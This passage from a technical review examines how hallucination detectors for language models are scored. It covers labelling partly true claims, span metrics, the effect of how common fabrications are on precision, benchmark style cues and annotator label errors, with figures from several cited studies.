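The pattern fits the calculation at the start of the section. A title search checks only one detail, so it misses errors in the others. Comparing more fields reduces the gap in detection between partial and complete fabrication, and a checker that compared every detail correctly would eliminate it. Current language models may nearly eliminate it for a single number in a short passage, but the medical results come mainly from GPT-4o, an older model, and from small models.

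A direct test would compare several false versions of each source sentence, with one, two, three or all of its details changed. The versions would have the same writer and length and would not be filtered by difficulty. Detection rates would then be compared at the same false positive rate. No published experiment appears to have done this.

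## How should detectors be scored when a claim is partly true?

A detector can score well or badly depending on what the test counts as the right answer. For claim B, the right answer could be "not supported", "contradicted", "75% supported" or a mark under "420".

### Four ways to label a claim

The table applies four common labelling rules to claim B, the claim with an added government grant, and claim C.

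| Rule | Claim B (420 for 240) | Added grant | Claim C (different study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| Three-way | Contradicted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Graded (share of facts supported) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Marked spans | "420" | "with a government grant" | The whole sentence |

Yes/no labels are enough for someone who will discard any claim that contains an error. But a test with only these labels cannot show whether a detector misses small errors more often than large ones. Three-way labels separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones, but they put the mostly accurate grant claim in the same class as claim C. The graded label separates those two claims but, like any average over atomic facts, depends on how finely a splitter divides the claim.

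Marked spans preserve the most information, and a program can derive a yes/no label from them. They also take the most work to produce, and some errors have no wrong word to mark. If a claim drops "not" from its source, every word in the claim may still appear in the source, so the annotator has to choose whether to mark the verb or the whole sentence.

The size of the labelled unit also matters. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a dataset of 3,224 answers to questions with source texts. Annotators labelled each sentence, and each answer received the strictest label given to any of its sentences. In one example, a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg gets the date and place right but adds "over 50,000 casualties", which the source excerpt does not mention, so the whole answer counts as unfaithful.

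### Where published rules disagree

Under most published rules, claim B counts as contradicted, but the rules differ on how serious that is. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a system that traces errors through several stages of AI-written text. Its instructions to annotators use the claim that India overtook China as the most populous country as of 2021. If the source articles give 2022, the right label is "At least one part is refuted". If they confirm the change but give no date, the right label is "Insufficient evidence". Claim B falls under the first label and the grant claim under the second. For scoring, both labels become "Not Fully Supported".

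In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) check the reasoning of AI agents on biomedical questions. They prompt a judge model to return "refuted" if the evidence contradicts part of a claim and supports another part, and "unverifiable" if the evidence doesn't address the claim. A refuted claim gets a penalty of 1 and an unverifiable one a penalty of 0.5.

Under these penalties, claim B counts as twice as bad as claim C, because the article contradicts claim B but doesn't mention a trial in Oslo. This makes some sense for Feng and colleagues, whose evidence comes partly from searches, because missing evidence may only mean that a search failed. When the source is fixed and complete, a score meant to measure how much of a claim is invented should penalize claim C more than claim B.

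The rules for conflicting sources also differ. Suppose another article puts the enrolment at 420. Metropolitansky and Larson let annotators resolve the conflict by comparing publication dates, for instance, but not by judging which article is more credible. If the conflict remains, they label the claim "inconclusive". Chen and colleagues tell annotators to consider each source's authority and expertise. Claim B could therefore be inconclusive under Metropolitansky and Larson's instructions but supported or contradicted under Chen and colleagues' instructions.

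The way expert ratings are combined can change a label. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* how a standard collection converts two sets of expert ratings into yes/no labels. A SummEval summary counts as consistent only if all three experts give it 5 out of 5, while a QAGS sentence passes if two of three experts accept it. A one-sentence summary that only two of the three experts consider flawless would therefore fail the SummEval rule but pass the QAGS rule.

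Annotators can still disagree when their instructions are clear. Five annotators labelled news claims for Metropolitansky and Larson, and their agreement beyond chance (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was 0.49. It was 0.68 on claims where no annotator reported uncertainty and 0.38 on the rest. Test designers could use such reports to score a detector separately on clear and disputed claims.

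### A citation for half a sentence

A yes/no rule cannot show that a citation supports only part of a sentence. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a sentence about network equipment with one citation at the end. The sentence states that a hub repeats everything it hears, whereas a switch is more intelligent and can identify and direct traffic. The cited passage supports the part about hubs, but no retrieved passage supports the part about switches.

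Keeping the citation may lead readers to trust the whole sentence, especially if they don't check the source. Removing it makes the whole sentence look unsupported and hides the evidence for the part about hubs. A writer could split the sentence in two and cite only the part about hubs, but an evaluator has to score the sentence as it stands.

When a cited passage supports only part of a sentence, a yes/no test of whether the passage entails the sentence gives the citation a score of zero, the same as for an irrelevant passage. Xu and colleagues instead rate citations from 1 to 5. They argue that a partly supported sentence should never get a 5, even with the best available citation, because a reader cannot fully verify it. Annotators can also add a special citation, numbered 0, to show that part of a sentence came from the model's own knowledge.

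This problem is worse for claim B. A citation to the article would make 420 look reliable to most readers, but it would also lead a careful reader to the correct figure. A graded score can reflect the citation's usefulness while still penalising the claim.

On 1,000 answers, an automatic version of Xu and colleagues' rating method had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings of individual statements. A rival method that used the same language model, GPT-4o, reached 0.61, and a yes/no entailment test with an older model reached 0.41. These results are encouraging for graded scores, but the human raters followed Xu and colleagues' guidelines, which favours their method. The method also considers whether a better source was available, so graded scoring may not explain all of the improvement.

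### Scoring marked words

Span scores compare the characters that a detector marks with those that people marked:

- precision = characters marked by both / characters marked by the detector
- recall = characters marked by both / characters marked by people
- overlap = characters marked by both / characters marked by either

The last measure is also called intersection over union. Claim B has 54 characters, including spaces and the full stop, and only the three in "420" are wrong. The table shows how four possible detectors score on claim B.

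| Detector marks | Precision | Recall | F1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "420" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "420 patients" | 25% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| The whole sentence | 6% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| "2021" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Yes/no scoring counts all four detectors as correct because each flags a claim that contains an error. The detector that marks "2021" is correct only by accident, and its mark would send a reader to the wrong detail. The detector that marks the whole sentence correctly flags the claim but doesn't help a reader find the error. Its recall is perfect, so recall alone would be a misleading score.

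Span scores can also be too harsh because they depend on where people drew the boundaries. In the ultrasound example from RAGTruth, the annotators marked the 58 characters "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". A detector that marked only the two wrong numbers would have a recall of 7%, even though it found exactly what needed correcting. Niu and colleagues publish an explanation for this span that quotes the correct range, and such notes could help evaluators identify the wrong words more precisely.

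Long spans dominate the score when a test adds up characters over a whole dataset. In the RAGTruth answers that Yamada and Arase used for testing, contradictions make up 2,349 of the 31,335 fabricated characters, or 7.5%. A detector could miss every contradiction and still have a recall of 92.5% if it found everything else. This is why their detector could reach 82.7% on these answers while finding only 14% of the contradicted text. Scoring detectors by the share of separate errors they find would give a wrong number the same weight as an invented sentence.

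The task that Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir entered at SemEval-2025, an annual language-processing competition, scored spans in two ways. Its "hard labels" marked each character as right or wrong, and the score was their overlap with the detector's labels. Its "soft labels" gave the probability that a character was wrong, based on the annotators' judgements, and the score was their correlation with the detector's probabilities. If all five annotators marked "420" in claim B and two also marked "patients", the soft labels would be 1 and 0.4. Soft labels let a detector get credit for being less certain where people disagree. The task supplied no source texts, so it tested factuality, not faithfulness.

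*MALTO at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Savelli, Koudounas and Giobergia, 2025) describes a system, entered in that task, that compares each word with the words a larger model would have written. The table gives results on 154 English answers.

| Method | Overlap (hard labels) | Correlation (soft labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Mark nothing | 0.032 | 0 |
| Mark everything | 0.349 | 0 |
| Savelli and colleagues | 0.311 | 0.324 |

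Marking every word gave a better overlap than the actual detector and came close to the 0.358 that Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir reported for English with their role-based system. The problem shows up in the correlation, because giving every character the same score provides no information about which ones are wrong.

When a detector marks an entire answer as wrong, its overlap score equals the share of the answer that is wrong. The score of 0.349 therefore implies that about a third of the average SemEval answer was labeled wrong, compared with about 4% of the text in the RAGTruth test set. Overlap scores from the two datasets are not comparable, and SemEval results may not carry over to claims with one wrong detail.

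Partial matches can also be more useful than their scores suggest. One answer placed a German town in the "Black Forest", and Savelli and colleagues' detector marked only "Black". The overlap is 5 of 12 characters, or 0.42, but most readers would know which name to check.

### When fabrications are rare

A simple formula gives the effect of rare fabrications on precision. If p is the share of claims that are fabricated, then

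precision = recall × p / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)).

The detector from the first section had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. When 50 of 1,000 claims were fabricated, it produced 40 correct flags and 95 false alarms, a precision of about 30%. The table shows the same detector at several error rates.

| Share fabricated | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 0.84 |
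| 20% | 67% | 0.73 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 7% | 0.14 |

The detector is equally good at telling true claims from false ones in every row. To reach 80% precision when 5% of claims are fabricated, it could wrongly flag only 10 of the 950 faithful claims, a false positive rate of about 1%.

The choice of score can also change which detector looks best. Metropolitansky and Larson tested two settings of their system on claims from book summaries, 14% of which were not fully supported. One setting rejects a claim after a single negative verdict, and the other needs three in a row.

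| Setting | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One negative verdict | 86.5% | 44.1% | 84.6% | 74.0% |
| Three in a row | 70.8% | 75.6% | 83.6% | 84.5% |

The first setting scores slightly higher on balanced accuracy, and the second scores much higher on macro F1. An editor who checks every flag might prefer the first, while someone who deletes flagged claims automatically would probably want the second. If recall and the false positive rate are reported, readers can calculate precision for their own error rate and choose a setting themselves.

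### How the benchmark changes the result

Chen and colleagues tested six versions of common detectors on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the errors on request, and on datasets of unprompted errors. F1 ranged from 0.825 to 0.996 on HaluEval, but no detector exceeded 0.694 on the unprompted errors. They conclude that errors written on request are easier to detect and that benchmarks built from them are misleading.

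Some of this difference comes from how common the errors are. Half the HaluEval answers are fabricated, compared with 35% in TRIVIA+ and about 18% in the RAGTruth test set, judging by the published precision, recall and accuracy. AUC does not depend on this share, so the table gives it alongside F1. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers from a model and measures whether they agree.

| Detector | HaluEval: F1 | HaluEval: AUC | RAGTruth: F1 | RAGTruth: AUC | TRIVIA+: F1 | TRIVIA+: AUC |
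|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.671 | 0.871 | 0.663 | 0.777 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.906 | 0.346 | 0.586 | 0.675 | 0.795 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.617 | 0.825 | 0.694 | 0.766 |

The conclusion holds for the fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT, since their F1 and AUC both fall sharply. The judge's F1 also drops, by 0.21 between HaluEval and RAGTruth, but its AUC rises slightly. The published figures imply that the judge caught 87% of the errors on HaluEval and wrongly flagged 24% of faithful answers, compared with 86% and 21% on RAGTruth. It was therefore no worse at detecting the unprompted errors in RAGTruth, and its F1 fell only because errors were rarer there.

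The share of fabricated answers also affects comparisons between short and long sources. In TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 was 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000. But fabricated answers were less common with the long sources (28%, compared with 40% for the short ones), which by itself would lower the judge's F1 by about 0.09. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50, more than twice the drop that the lower share of fabricated answers would explain, so long sources probably made its task harder.

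Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model on the test data, so the F1 scores for these two detectors are optimistic. TRIVIA+ is also not a random sample of model output, because its makers tried to find more errors by selecting questions on which a large model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. This could leave out some subtle errors, although detectors' AUC differed by at most 0.05 between answers with more and less overlap.

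### When the labels are wrong

A detector loses points when it flags a real error that the human labelers missed. To measure how often this happens, Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check 235 summaries from QAGS and 1,600 from SummEval. Two people then reviewed cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree, including all 41 from QAGS and 100 of the 242 from SummEval.

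When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of the QAGS cases and 87% of the SummEval cases. Both models flagged 44 summaries that the original annotators had passed, and the reviewers confirmed an error in 43 of them. The reviewers agreed with the models on only 27 of the 40 summaries that both models passed and the annotators had failed. The original annotators seem to have missed real errors more often than they marked false ones, which is consistent with the many unmarked errors later found in RAGTruth.

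Correcting the labels raised the models' measured accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points, which probably overstates the improvement. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they saw each model's explanation before deciding. If they couldn't agree, a vote of five settled the label, with the two models' verdicts counting as two of the votes. Nobody reviewed cases where both models' verdicts matched a wrong label, and the SummEval figures were calculated as if the 142 unreviewed cases resembled the 100 reviewed ones. A fairer review would hide the models' verdicts from the reviewers and include a random sample of undisputed cases.

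Labeling errors distort detector scores most when fabrications are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are fabricated, and annotators mislabel 5% of the fabricated claims and 5% of the faithful ones. They will then label about 48 fabricated claims and about 48 faithful claims as fabricated. Of these, a perfect detector would flag only the 48 that are truly fabricated, so its measured recall would be only 50%.

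Using a language model to write the labels can inflate a detector's score. Chen and colleagues added a few worked examples to their LLM judge's prompt and scored this version against labels from the original judge. Its F1 was 0.93 against those labels and 0.69 against human labels. The higher score mostly measures how much two versions of the same judge agree. Labels from a different model would reduce this problem but not remove it, because judges from different developers can make the same mistakes.

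### Answers that give themselves away

A detector can also score well without comparing a claim with its source, if fabricated answers differ from faithful ones in length or style. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested this with a simple classifier that receives only the answer. It uses six features:

- the number of negations
- whether the answer opens with a negation
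- how often it hedges
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

On HaluEval's question-answering set, where fabricated answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, the classifier had an AUC of 0.973. The ensemble of similarity and NLI that Faujdar and Kadvani tested reached only 0.873 on the same task, although it had access to the source. The comparison is not quite fair, because the classifier learned the pattern from labelled HaluEval answers. Still, a high score on this set is no evidence that a detector checks facts, particularly if the detector was trained on similar data. The near-perfect score of the fine-tuned model in the previous table may have the same explanation.

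Other benchmarks have the same flaw. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval, and the classifier had an AUC of 0.971 on those examples. On MedHallu, where Kwok and colleagues also found style cues, its AUC was 0.821, compared with 0.710 for length alone.

Namjoo and colleagues propose repairing such datasets by repeatedly removing the pair of answers that most strengthens the pattern, then restoring any pair that does no harm. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this reduced 790 pairs to 476 and lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. The method removes only cues that someone thought to measure, and it can change the mix of questions. For example, removing pairs with many negations could leave too few of them to test whether a detector notices a dropped "not".

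Minimal pairs avoid most of these cues. Claim B and a copy of its source sentence have the same length, the same vocabulary apart from one number, and no negations. Running the detector once with the source removed is still worthwhile, because if its score barely changes, the detector is relying on the answer's style or on remembered facts.

### What a sound test reports

A single detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much of each fabricated claim is false. Suppose a detector catches 95% of complete fabrications and 40% of claims with one wrong detail. Its overall recall is about 90% on a test where 90% of the fabrications are complete and the rest have one wrong detail, but about 46% if only 10% are complete. A test should therefore report recall separately for claims with one wrong detail, several wrong details and no correct details, using the same threshold for all three.

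Results by type of error are just as important, because the errors a detector misses may depend on its method. Yamada and Arase's detector found unsupported text much more easily than contradictions. In TRIVIA+, by contrast, all six detectors caught contradicted answers at least slightly more often than unsupported ones, though the difference was statistically significant for only one. The published rates are consistent with there being only 27 unsupported answers, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Numbers, names, negations, relations and added details each need enough examples for a useful estimate.

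A test should also vary the evidence it gives the detector. As in MedFabric, it can supply the correct passage, no passage or a wrong one, but it should report recall and the false positive rate for each condition. Some of the wrong passages should be near matches, such as a report on Dr Osei's trial in Kumasi.

The main results should come from errors that models made without being told to. Collecting such errors takes a lot of work. If 5% of claims are fabricated, annotators must check about 1,000 claims to find 50, and a measured recall of 80% on those 50 still has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Researchers can reduce the work by selecting outputs that are likely to contain errors, as in TRIVIA+, but they then need a separate random sample to estimate how common errors are and how many false alarms users will get. Planted errors are still useful for testing rare types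 of error, if researchers report those results separately.
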